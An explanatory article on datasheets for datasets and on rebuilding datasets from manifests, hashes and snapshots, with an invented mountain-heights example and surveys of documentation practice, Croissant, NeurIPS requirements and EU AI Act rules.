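# Datasheets for datasets and rebuilding a dataset from its released manifest

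## What it means to rebuild a dataset

A dataset is a collection of records that a program can read, such as rows in a table, labelled sentences or pictures with captions. Some datasets come from new measurements, but many come from an existing source, such as a website, a medical registry or an encyclopedia. To make a dataset from an existing source, someone writes a program that reads the source, picks out the relevant parts, puts them into a standard form and saves the result as files. One run of that program is called a *build*.

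To *rebuild* a dataset is to run the program again on the same recorded inputs, under the same rules, to get the same dataset. *Replication* is looser, and means making a new dataset that fits the description of an old one, without the original inputs. Real attempts often fall somewhere between, because an outsider has either the code or the inputs in full, but only part of the other.

Two kinds of document can help someone rebuild a dataset. A *datasheet* answers a set list of written questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains and how its makers gathered it. A *manifest* is a machine-readable list of the exact input files, code, software environment, settings and output files of one build. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed the datasheet by analogy with the sheets that accompany electronic components. Their secondary aim was to help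 researchers without access to a dataset reconstruct it from its datasheet. They said they did not intend datasheets for tracking versions or provenance, the record of where data came from. A stranger probably could not recover the same dataset without knowing which version of the source it came from, so whether this aim is realistic depends a good deal on what "reconstruct" means.

### Why an outsider would want to

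Sometimes people rebuild a dataset because they doubt it, or simply to check it. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat an earlier study of code snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The earlier paper said that snippets shorter than ten lines had been removed, but the released data held 42,158 snippets of nine lines. The collection script had not been shared, and without it the replicators could not get the same number of snippets from the same archive. They also could not confirm that every snippet broke a coding rule, because 153,159 of the 336,643 snippets had parse errors (places where the checking tool could not make sense of the code) and no rule violations. When asked, the earlier authors explained that they had set the minimum at nine lines and counted parse errors as violations. The data were as they intended, but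 the paper described them incorrectly, so someone working only from the paper would have unknowingly built a different dataset.

Other people want to repair or enlarge a dataset. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) recommends that makers publish open-source code along with any dataset of climate impacts drawn from texts, so that users can reproduce, inspect, correct and extend the dataset. Users need the code to make lasting corrections, because the next build overwrites any changes made only to the finished files.

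Files also go missing. BookCorpus, a collection of free e-books that Google used in training its language model BERT, was available on its makers' website for some years. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found that no official public copy remained and that the makers were advising visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords, the e-book site the books had come from.

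A source can also lose data between releases. SEER, the cancer registry programme of the US National Cancer Institute, publishes its data in groups of regional registries. Its April 2022 release left out Detroit, so the groups known as SEER 9, 13 and 18 became SEER 8, 12 and 17. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an effort to reconstruct published SEER studies. The effort concentrated on studies of SEER 9 because a supplement still covers that group, including Detroit, for 1975 to 2018. Nobody can recover the exact historical SEER 13 and 18 cohorts from the current releases.

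Sometimes the files exist but their makers may not be allowed to share them. *AuthBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising authors by their writing, includes the text of public-domain books but only a manifest for Amazon reviews and posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, where the redistribution terms are restrictive or unclear. *Lit2Vec* (2026), a collection of chemistry papers, keeps the full text private but releases code, manifests and the date of the exact source release (31 December 2024) so that others can rebuild it. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) contains 122 million documents from German academic websites. European law leaves it unsettled whether anyone may redistribute such a collection, so the team published an index of web addresses and a tool for fetching the pages. Ordinary users can get the complete version of any of these datasets only by rebuilding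 it.

*RXSynth* (2026), a collection of Java programming errors, comes with a datasheet, generation scripts and logs of which records its makers accepted or rejected, but outsiders still cannot reconstruct some of the original construction stages from start to finish. Several stages relied on language models that other companies host and may change, so the makers saved the models' outputs where they had them. Users can at least reanalyse those outputs.

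### Wikipedia, Wikidata and frozen copies

Wikipedia has a separate edition for each language, made up of pages that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Each time an editor saves a page, the software stores a new *revision*, a complete version of the page with its own number, and keeps the earlier ones. An ordinary link leads to the newest revision, while a link with a revision number keeps leading to that revision even after the page changes. If administrators delete the page, ordinary readers can no longer see any of its revisions.

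Many pages open with an *infobox*, the panel of short facts beside the first paragraph. In the page's source code, an infobox is a list of named fields and values, so a mountain's page may contain the line `elevation_ft = 9200`. A program can read that far more easily than a sentence, but the editors who fill in the fields differ in their units and habits.

Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, consists of structured statements rather than articles. Each statement has a subject, a property and a value, such as a mountain, its elevation above sea level, and 9,200 feet. A statement can also have qualifiers, such as the date of a survey, and references to outside sources. All languages share the same statements. Roughly, Wikidata stores in database-ready form the facts that people wrote out in Wikipedia's articles.

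Both projects change constantly, so a repeatable build has to start from a *snapshot*, a copy frozen at a stated time. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs both projects, publishes snapshots as bulk files called *dumps*.

Two people can check whether they hold the same file by comparing *hashes*, or checksums, which are short strings that a fixed formula computes from a file's contents. Matching hashes are much stronger evidence than a matching file name and date. One common formula, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, however long the input is. The same input always gives the same string, and a tiny change to the input gives a very different one. For example, the hash of `hello` begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of `Hello` with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so people treat files with equal hashes as identical.

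In *Signing data citations enables data verification and citation persistence*, Elliott, Poelen and Fortes (2023) argue that data citations should include a hash of the data. A citation usually gives an identifier or a web address, and the data behind it can change while the identifier stays the same, which they call *content drift*. A hash in the citation lets a reader detect that the data has changed, but not how much. The hashes differ whether someone has altered one comma in a table of a million rows or replaced the whole table.

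### An invented table of mountain heights

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. The mountains, the numbers and the dates in it are all invented. Suppose a researcher wants a table of mountain heights in metres and takes them from Wikipedia infoboxes, using a snapshot dated 1 March 2026. The program finds four pages, reads the height field in each, converts feet to metres, rounds to the nearest metre and writes a file with four rows. (Some real infoboxes draw their values from Wikidata. Here editors typed all four into the pages.)

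| Mountain | Infobox on 1 March | Height in the dataset | What happens to the page afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Orrel | 2,914 m | 2,914 m | Nothing |
| Keld Peak | 9,200 ft | 2,804 m | Nothing |
| Mount Tavin | 3,120 m | 3,120 m | On 10 March an editor changes the height to 3,112 m |
| Sarn Fell | 1,871 m | 1,871 m | In May an administrator deletes the page |

In June a stranger reads about the table and wants a copy. Whether they can get one depends on what the researcher kept and published, and on how closely their copy must match the original.

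### Four degrees of success

The strictest result is *identical bytes*, where the stranger's file matches the researcher's in every character and the hashes agree. Programmers have worked on this standard for software, to show that a finished program came from its published source code. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* requires that any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions be able to recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified outputs. The authors or distributors decide which outputs count, and they usually leave out logs. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* distinguishes a reproducible build from one *verified* as reproducible, meaning that someone independent has repeated it and got the same result. If several outsiders get matching files and one does not, the file that differs deserves a closer look.

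A rebuilt file can fail to match the original byte for byte for trivial reasons. The stranger's program might write the four mountains in a different order, or save a spreadsheet where the researcher saved plain text. The hashes would then differ even though every height is right. *Identical content* in different files is therefore a separate degree, and for most research it is as good as identical bytes. Dataverse's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)* describes one way to test for it. Dataverse is software for research data archives, and its method puts the data into a standard form and then computes a hash of that form. A table has the same fingerprint whether it is saved for SPSS or Stata, two statistics programs with different file formats. The standard form involves some approximation, so someone has to decide which differences count. Treating 2,804 metres and 2,804.16 metres as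 the same content is surely fine for a hiking map, but a surveyor might need the distinction.

A *close match* is a dataset that differs from the original in ways the stranger can count. Suppose the stranger has no snapshot and runs the researcher's program on live Wikipedia in June. Two of the four original rows are unchanged, Mount Tavin is listed as 8 metres lower, and Sarn Fell is missing. The stranger can then judge whether these differences matter for the purpose at hand. To count them, though, the stranger needs the original table, or at least a hash of each of its rows.

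Idahl and colleagues had that, and on 3 August 2026 they measured how much of their own collection an outsider could still recover from the live web. They drew 10,000 records for web pages and 10,000 for PDF files and applied stricter and stricter tests. Their tool could still download 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs. To find near matches they cut each text into overlapping runs of five words and compared the new set of runs, *A*, with the archived set, *B*, by Jaccard similarity:

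J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score is the number of runs that the two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Texts with identical sets of runs score 1, and Idahl and colleagues set the threshold for a close match at 0.8. They sampled the documents with the highest quality scores more heavily than the rest. Corrected for that, their figures imply that about 9% of the web pages and 25% of the PDFs met the threshold. Exact copies of the archived text made up 5% of the web pages and 8% of the PDFs. Some individual records were therefore rebuilt exactly, but the collection as a whole was far from a close match.

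More than half of the PDFs that the tool downloaded were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files, but only 36% of these identical files yielded the stored text. The program that reads text off the page images does not always give the same output for the same file.

The last degree of rebuilding is a *similar dataset* made by the same method. The stranger has only the sentence "mountain heights from Wikipedia infoboxes", without the original program or snapshot, and writes a new program, which may find six mountains or forty. This is replication, and BookCorpus is the best-known case. Its makers reported 11,038 books. BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 version that followed the same approach, has 17,868. A replica like that can be good enough for training another model, and it can show whether a result holds up on fresh data of the same kind, but it can't reveal faults in the original files. Bandy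 and Vincent obtained the original BookCorpus files through a security hole in the makers' website and found at most 7,185 different books among the 11,038. Some books appeared as many as five times, and 98 files were empty. Reconstruction from a datasheet alone, which Gebru and colleagues hoped for, will probably produce only a similar dataset in most cases, because a prose description seldom specifies the exact inputs.

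None of the four degrees concerns truth. If an editor measured Keld Peak badly, a perfect rebuild will contain the bad measurement.

### FactNet

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) covers the same two Wikimedia projects at a much larger scale. It links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to 3.01 billion places in 316 language editions of Wikipedia where a sentence, an infobox field or a table cell expresses the same fact. It was built from dumps dated 1 November 2025. The standard release contains *pointers*, addresses that locate a piece of text without copying it, and the text itself comes in a separate pack under Wikipedia's licence. Shen and colleagues describe FactNet as fully *deterministic*, meaning that the same input dumps, parser versions and configuration always produce the same output. (A parser is a program that splits a page's source code into its parts.) They aim for a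 rebuild to match every file in the release byte for byte. An outsider would need the November 2025 dumps, since later ones would contain different revisions, as well as the same parser versions and settings.

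## Writing a datasheet, and what it leaves out

Electronic components, even cheap ones, come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In "Datasheets for Datasets", Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for data used to train and test machine learning models. They posted a first draft in March 2018 and published the final version in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021. An engineer can use a component's datasheet to decide whether the part suits a circuit, but not to manufacture the part. Similarly, a dataset's datasheet can help people decide whether to use the data, but it usually doesn't contain enough detail to rebuild the dataset.

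"Datasheets for Datasets" is aimed mainly at dataset makers and users. Datasheets are meant to get makers to think harder about their assumptions and possible harms while they are still building a dataset, and to tell users enough to pick a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it.

Gebru and colleagues took about two years to settle the questions. They first tried them on a collection of face photographs and a collection of film reviews, which they chose largely because the original documentation was so good. Even so, they had to mark some answers about the film reviews as unknown. Product teams at two large American technology companies also tried the questions. The teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were mixed in with the practical ones, so Gebru and colleagues removed the separate section for them. After lawyers reviewed and commented on the list, factual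 questions replaced those that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations.

### Seven groups of questions

The final version has 57 questions in seven groups. Each group ends with "Any other comments?", which leaves 50 other questions. Nine of those apply only to data about people. Makers may skip any question that does not apply.

The *motivation* questions cover why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it. The *composition* questions cover what each record represents, how many records there are, what is missing, any known errors and whether the dataset relies on external resources. The *collection process* questions cover how the makers obtained each record, with what tools, over what period, and who did the work for what pay. Makers should read the composition and collection questions before they gather any data, while they can still change their plans, and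 answer them afterward.

*Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling* covers everything done to the data between the source and the finished file. Again, makers read the questions before the work and answer them afterwards. Under *uses* they list what people have done with the dataset, what else it might suit and what it should not be used for. The last two groups are *distribution* (who gets the dataset, how, when and under what licence) and *maintenance* (who looks after it, how to reach them, and what happens to corrections and old versions). Makers should answer both before they distribute the dataset, and should answer the distribution questions even before sharing it with colleagues in their own organisation.

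For the invented table of mountain heights, the answers might look like this:

| Group | Evasive answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "For research purposes." | "To label a hiking map with heights to the nearest metre. One researcher made the table, without a grant." |
| Composition | "Mountain heights from Wikipedia." | "Four rows, each with a mountain's name and its height in metres. The heights come from Wikipedia infoboxes, which editors can change at any time." |
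| Collection process | "A script gathered the data." | "The program read every page with a mountain infobox and a height in the snapshot of 1 March 2026. It took no sample." |
| Preprocessing | "We cleaned the data." | "The program converted feet to metres and rounded to the nearest metre. The original infoboxes and the program are in the same folder as the table." |
| Uses | "Suitable for many tasks." | "Suitable for map labels. Unsuitable for surveying, because nobody compared the heights with a survey." |
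| Distribution | "Available on request." | "Free to download from 1 April 2026, with a permanent identifier and a licence file." |
| Maintenance | "We will update it as needed." | "The researcher will keep every version online and list corrections beside the file. No updates are planned." |

The evasive answers are all true, so a reviewer who checks only for blanks would accept them. Writing "we don't know" is more useful, because the reader then knows what they still need to find out.

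The questions about people don't apply to the table of mountains, but they do apply to many datasets that seem to be about something else. Gebru and colleagues count any text that people wrote as data about people. FactNet also has many individuals among its subjects. One composition question is whether a dataset identifies subpopulations, such as groups by age or gender, and how they are distributed. Shen and colleagues report that 77% of the people in FactNet whose sex or gender is recorded in Wikidata are male and 22% are female, which would answer this question.

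### The questions that matter for a rebuild

Most of the 50 questions help someone decide whether to use a dataset. The few that help someone rebuild it don't cover everything they would need.

The most important question is whether the dataset is self-contained or relies on outside resources such as websites or other datasets. If it does rely on them, its makers should also explain whether anyone guarantees that these resources will continue to exist and stay the same, whether there is an official archived copy of the complete dataset, including those resources, from when it was made, and what licences or fees apply. The question is useful, but it is about using the dataset rather than rebuilding it. A finished table of four heights works without Wikipedia, so the researcher could truthfully write "self-contained", and the stranger who wants to rebuild the table would not learn whether the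 source still exists.

Shen and colleagues provide the source information needed to rebuild FactNet. They write that it relies only on Wikimedia's dumps and that its manifest records which versions it used. Each record also includes the ID of the original Wikidata statement, or of the Wikipedia page and revision.

Two more questions cover whether the dataset is a sample from something larger and, if so, how the makers drew it. Suppose the researcher had kept only two of the four mountains, picked at random. "Two of four, with equal chances" would be a complete answer. But there are six possible pairs, so a stranger who followed that description would have a one in six chance of getting the same pair. To get it every time, the stranger would need the same program and its *random seed* (the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices), but none of the questions cover the seed.

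A rebuilder would most like to know whether the makers saved the raw data and whether their software is available. Both questions are in the preprocessing group, and makers who did no preprocessing may skip them. Someone who regards converting feet to metres as part of copying the heights, not as preprocessing, would skip them in good faith.

Errata and old versions help others check a rebuilt table. Suppose the researcher noticed the later edit to Mount Tavin, corrected the table to match and replaced the file without a note. A stranger who then rebuilt the table from the snapshot of 1 March would get 3,120, find 3,112 in the published file, and probably conclude that the rebuild had gone wrong. A list of corrections would explain the difference, and a saved copy of the first version would let the stranger confirm that the rebuild had worked.

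None of the 57 questions calls for a hash, a revision number, or the software's version or settings. Careful dataset creators might add these under "Any other comments?", but a datasheet can be complete without them.

### Limits in the draft and in the published version

The January 2020 draft contained both the warning about versions and provenance and a warning that datasheets are not proof of what a dataset contains. Neither is in the published 2021 version. The claim about reconstruction, however, became weaker. According to the draft, researchers without access to a dataset could use its datasheet to "reconstruct the dataset". In the published version, Gebru and colleagues say only that such researchers may be able to create "alternative datasets with similar characteristics".

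The published wording is more accurate because it describes replication, which the questions can support. It is a pity that the warnings were removed, though, because both still hold. A dataset's makers write the datasheet themselves, and nobody has to check it against the files. If BookCorpus's makers had written one at the time, it would presumably have contained the same inflated book count they reported.

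In the final version, Gebru and colleagues do acknowledge the difficulty of datasets that keep changing. If a dataset changes only occasionally, they recommend a new datasheet with each version. For data that change very frequently, they suggested in the 2020 draft altering the questions, for example by asking for the number of records per second instead of a total. A dataset built from a snapshot of Wikipedia avoids the problem because it doesn't change when Wikipedia does. The problem may return for FactNet, however, because Shen and colleagues plan to replace their full releases with small packages of updates from Wikimedia's stream of edits. If users could apply these packages one by one, two people might have different versions of FactNet, and one datasheet could not describe both exactly.

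### Data statements, data cards and nutrition labels

Several other formats compete with datasheets or borrow from them. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* in 2018 for language datasets. These add detail about the people involved, such as the native language or social background of those who labelled the data. These details matter a great deal for a collection of conversations but hardly at all for a table of mountain heights. Gebru and colleagues suggest that makers add these questions to a language dataset's datasheet.

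A *data card*, a format from Google, is a less detailed version of a datasheet, designed so that busy teams will fill it in and readers from any field can follow it. Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models and datasets, calls the description on each dataset's page a *dataset card*.

The *dataset nutrition label* adds numbers computed from the data. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way for data specialists to judge quickly whether a dataset suits their purpose by scanning its missing values, summary statistics and correlations. The label emphasizes reflection less than a datasheet does, although a later edition added some of the datasheet questions.

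All three formats are for people who want to use a dataset, but a rebuilder can also use the label's numbers to check a rebuilt copy. The mean height in the researcher's table is 2,677 metres. A stranger who ran the program on live Wikipedia in June, after the edit to Mount Tavin and the deletion of Sarn Fell, would get a mean of 2,943 metres and would know that the tables differed. Matching means would not prove that the tables were the same, since different tables can share a mean.

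### How much makers fill in

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked how much of this information popular datasets come with. They took the 25 most popular datasets, judged mostly by downloads, from each of four public repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository. They read only each dataset's download page and scored it against a checklist drawn largely from the datasheet questions. Each item got a 1 if they could find the information, a 0 if they could not, and "not applicable" if it made no sense for that dataset. A dataset's score was the average of its ones and zeros.

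Very few datasets scored above 50%. Items on uses scored highest, followed by those on motivation, while items on collection and processing scored lowest. The table shows some of the items most relevant to rebuilding a dataset, as percentages of the datasets to which each item applied.

| Information on the page | All | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the makers acquired the data | 53% | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% |
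| When they collected it | 19% | 4% | 48% | 12% | 12% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% | 32% | 24% | 56% | 44% |
| Updates to the dataset | 38% | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Errata | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What happens to old versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By contrast, 95% of the pages described tasks for which people had already used the dataset. Rondina and colleagues conclude that dataset makers write for people who want to use the data and put little effort into describing how they produced it. The average for collection is low partly because almost no page covered consent, ethical review or effects on the people in the data. About half the pages gave a basic account of how the data came about.

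What makers document seems to depend a lot on the repository. They tend to fill in the fields on a site's standard form and rarely volunteer anything else. For instance, every OpenML and UCI page described the licence, compared with 48% of Hugging Face pages. All the UCI pages and 92% of the Hugging Face pages linked to papers that use the dataset, but none of the Kaggle or OpenML pages did. This is fairly encouraging, because changing a few web forms is easier than changing the habits of thousands of people.

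The study has some weaknesses as evidence about rebuilding. Its checklist had no item for outside resources, saved raw data or processing software, so it does not show how often dataset makers answer the questions that matter most for rebuilding. The study counted information from a paper about the dataset only if it was also on the download page. The results are also older than the study's date suggests, because it first appeared in the proceedings of a 2023 conference. Hugging Face has grown greatly since Rondina and colleagues collected their data.

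It is hard to tell whether popular datasets are documented better or worse than most. Rondina and colleagues point out that many popular datasets date from a time when fewer people cared about documentation. But the more recent *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that more popular datasets tend to have more complete data cards, which suggests that the typical dataset is documented less well than those in the sample. It also found less complete cards where makers had paid crowdworkers to label the data (a correlation of −0.38), perhaps because nobody had an overview of the whole job.

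### Why so many tools have changed so little

Many tools exist for documenting datasets. In early 2025, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues searched databases, repositories and conference proceedings and found 59 relevant publications, of which 51 proposed a tool and eight studied existing ones. The proposed tools include question lists, templates, applications and a few machine-readable formats such as Croissant. Most date from 2022 to 2024. They also identified four patterns that may explain why adoption has lagged.

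Designers of dataset documentation disagree about what it is for. Some, like Gebru and colleagues, want dataset makers to reflect. Others want users to be able to scrutinise a dataset quickly, or want to repair archives full of unlabelled copies. Designers in all three groups tended to propose their tools without evidence that the tools achieved these aims, though later studies supplied some for the better-known ones.

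Designers also tend to build general tools without asking the people who would use them. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving users in the design, and only two described both collecting users' views and incorporating them into the tool.

The remaining patterns concern work that designers leave to somebody else. Designers seldom discuss how much labour their tools require, although one study in the review reported that creating a template for FactSheets, a related format, took between six and 24 hours. Some questions require records that the person filling in the form may not have, such as what a contractor paid its workers. Designers also usually put off connecting their tools to the databases and platforms that people already use, or assume that enthusiastic users will do it.

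In a study that the review cites, practitioners had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with their dataset would need to know. This is the most relevant finding for rebuilding a dataset. Because the researcher with the mountain table already knows that the heights come from the snapshot of 1 March, they may not think to write it down.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend a pause in designing new tools and would rather institutions took on some of the work that now falls to individuals. Their review covers only English-language publications, most of them Western, but the advice seems sensible given how little the existing tools have been tested.

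### Should a language model write the datasheet?

A language model could draft datasheets when people don't fill them in, but Gebru and colleagues opposed automation from the start. Although they granted that it is convenient, the main purpose of a datasheet is to make the people writing it think about what they are doing, and people who receive a finished draft can skip that thinking.

The main argument for automation is that the alternative is often no documentation. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and concluded that poor documentation is better than none, even though automatic methods often introduce errors and biases. Appel prefers interactive tools, which guide a person through the questions so that they still do some of the reflection. The number of datasets is also a problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*,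 note that sites such as Hugging Face now host more than two million models and datasets, many from people without the time to document them properly.

The quality of the drafts depends on the model and the document. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, had two models extract datasheet-style answers from 12 scientific papers about datasets. GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time and Flan-UL2 69%, though GPT-3.5 was more likely to make things up. Both models are long out of date. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, generated *model cards*, which describe trained models instead of datasets, for 48 models on Hugging Face. More than half of the cards were fully correct, and most of the errors in the rest were minor.

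Language models appear to be worse at documenting datasets than at documenting models. Zhang and colleagues gave ten language models a research paper and had them write a card for the model or dataset it introduced. Other language models graded the cards from 1 to 5. All ten scored lower on data cards than on model cards. The best scored 4.30 on data cards, compared with 4.55 on model cards, and its data cards covered about 70% of the fields in the reference versions. Across the ten models, average coverage fell below half for abstract subjects such as ethics and maintenance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the papers, which tend to treat a dataset as secondary and say little about its privacy, security or upkeep. They advise treating every generated card as a draft for a person to check.

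The ten models were mostly small or cheap ones from 2025, and today's best would probably miss less. But the experiment cannot measure how much of the truth a card captures, because language models also wrote the reference cards, from the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page. If the dataset's makers never wrote a fact down, it would be missing from both cards, and comparing them would not reveal the gap. *Less Is More?* (2026), a study of short dataset descriptions written by language models, found that giving a model extra context about a dataset can make the description worse.

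Gebru and colleagues' objection is convincing for some questions and weak for others. Only the makers know why they wanted the dataset, and they should be the ones to think about how it could cause harm. The benefit of reflecting on the number of rows or the date of a snapshot is much less obvious, and people get such facts wrong. In the Stack Overflow case, the researchers described their own rule for short snippets incorrectly in their paper. A tool that read the rule from their script might well have got it right. These are also the facts a rebuilder needs most, and the build program can write them to a file as it runs, without a language model.

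## What conferences, repositories and laws require

Until recently, most dataset makers could choose whether to document their work. Since 2025 a leading machine learning conference has required a machine-readable description with every dataset paper, and the European Union and California now require AI companies to publish some information about their training data. Helping outsiders rebuild a dataset was not the main purpose of these rules. But many makers will document little more than they have to, so it matters how close each rule comes to requiring the information a rebuild needs.

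### Croissant

Croissant is a format for describing a dataset so that a program can find its files, download them and load them correctly. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, released version 1.0 in 2024 and version 1.1 in January 2026. A Croissant file is written in JSON, a common notation for named values, and usually contains no data beyond a few examples.

Croissant builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their datasets to search engines. Google Research's *Croissant* lists four layers that the format adds:

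- *Metadata* covers general facts such as the name, licence and creator.
- *Resources* are the files. Each entry has an address and a format, and can include a SHA-256 hash.
- *Organisation* covers the records inside the files. A *record set* might be all the rows of a table, and each of its fields has a data type and a source, such as a column.
- *Machine learning semantics* covers how people will use the records, for instance which ones are for training a model and which for testing it.

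A responsible-AI extension adds written answers about matters such as biases and personal information, much like parts of a datasheet. Here is part of a Croissant file for the invented mountain table, with an invented and shortened hash:

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "mountain-heights",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "heights.csv",
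    "contentUrl": "heights.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv",
    "sha256": "5d1e0c...a94f"
  }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "mountains",
    "field": [{
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "mountains/height_m",
      "dataType": "sc:Integer",
      "source": {
        "fileObject": { "@id": "heights.csv" },
        "extract": { "column": "height_m" }
      }
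    }]
  }],
  "rai:dataLimitations": "Unsuitable for surveying.",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "urn:dataset:wikipedia-2026-03-01" }
}
```

With this file, a stranger can confirm that their copy of the table matches the researcher's, and a program can load the heights as whole numbers. The last line names the snapshot, but to rebuild the table, the stranger would also need the program that read the infoboxes and the rule for converting feet to metres. Croissant has a few simple transformations, such as picking out part of a file name, but they are for loading finished files and don't include unit conversion.

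MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends an existing web standard for recording where a whole dataset, a single file or even an individual value came from. The researcher could go further by listing the Wikipedia dump with its own hash and adding an entry for the build, including the software that ran it. A Croissant file with all these details would be close to a manifest, but nearly all of them are optional.

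Even the hash is optional in the MLCommons specification, although MLCommons strongly recommends one for every file in a versioned dataset. Several of the specification's examples have "sha256" values of 32 or 40 characters instead of 64, so no file could match them. These are only illustrations, but they show that a description can look correct and still easily contain a useless hash.

MLCommons advises makers of a *live dataset*, one whose data keeps changing, to omit the hash for any file they expect to update. They should also keep the same version number unless the structure changes or users would notice a major change in meaning. This prevents constant checksum errors, but two people could then have different data under the same version number, with no hash to tell them apart. The specification also includes an arrangement that is better for repeating a build. The maker saves each day's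 data as a new file and never changes it afterwards, so every file can have a hash even as the dataset grows.

### NeurIPS and Hugging Face

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a separate track for dataset papers. Its 2025 *Instruction Guide* required authors to give reviewers a working link to the data and a Croissant file, and to confirm that they had run the file through an online validator. The organisers could reject a paper without review if the file was invalid or the data inaccessible. If a paper was accepted, its authors had to make the data public by the deadline for the final version.

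The 2026 rules keep these requirements and add the responsible-AI fields. Authors must now describe the data's limitations, biases, sensitive information, valid uses and social impact, and state whether any of the data is synthetic. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) presented the change as a way to reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions.

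Authors also have to fill in two fields that are more useful for a rebuild. One identifies the datasets from which they derived their own, and the other describes how they collected, cleaned, filtered and labelled the data. NeurIPS asks for the cleaning and filtering details "to make the data pipeline reproducible".

The requirements are weaker than that purpose suggests. A source needs only an identifier, typically a web address, so the researcher with the mountain table could presumably enter Wikipedia's address without the snapshot date. NeurIPS's required core fields don't include a version number or hash. The validator checks whether the file is complete enough and whether the data will load, but not whether the description is true. It would probably accept "We cleaned the data" as an account of the processing, though a reviewer might well object.

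NeurIPS requires authors to submit code, including the program that built a dataset, only when the paper's main contribution is reusable and executable, such as a data generator or a benchmark suite. It strongly encourages code for other papers. The call for papers also requires the code for all accepted papers to be public by the final deadline, and it is not clear how this fits with the exemption at submission. Readers can therefore count on getting the finished dataset from a 2026 NeurIPS paper, but whether they can rebuild it still depends on how careful the authors were.

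Hugging Face requires much less, and people can publish a dataset there without a dataset card. A card is a text file with a block at the top for details such as the licence, language and approximate size. Hugging Face offers a longer template that covers the source data and its processing, but filling it in is optional. The template's default answer is "More Information Needed", and many dataset makers leave that text unchanged.

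The site also keeps a history of each dataset's files, so users can download a particular past version of the finished data. For datasets in a supported format, it automatically generates the core of a Croissant file. It can't fill in the provenance or responsible-AI fields, because it has only the files and no information about how the makers produced them.

### Datasheets for high-risk systems in the EU

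The word "datasheets" appears in Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The annex lists what must be in the technical documentation of a *high-risk* system, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Where relevant, this includes datasheets on where the training data came from, what it covers, and how the company obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it.

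The EU AI Act does not define a datasheet, so companies need not use the questions from Gebru and colleagues. Good answers to those questions would probably cover most of what Annex IV requires. Annex IV does not mention hashes, source versions or the build program's settings, and the answers would leave them out too.

The gaps hardly matter to outsiders, because the documentation isn't public. The company must keep it for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. Inspectors can also obtain the training data when they need it for their work, so they don't have to rebuild it. They might still want to repeat part of the build to check whether the company cleaned its data as it described.

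These duties are not yet in force. Companies were to comply from August 2026, but in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The data governance duties themselves are unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

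### The EU's public summary of training data

The AI Act has a separate rule for *general-purpose* models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under Article 53(1)(d), the companies that provide them must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The Act's preamble describes this summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission turned these phrases into a form in July 2025, and the level of detail varies with the kind of data:

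| Kind of data | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each "large" one and a link to it, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
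| Material it scraped from websites | The crawlers it used and how they behaved, the months of collection, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data from its users | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Text or images made by other AI models | The names of models on the market, and a description of any others |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

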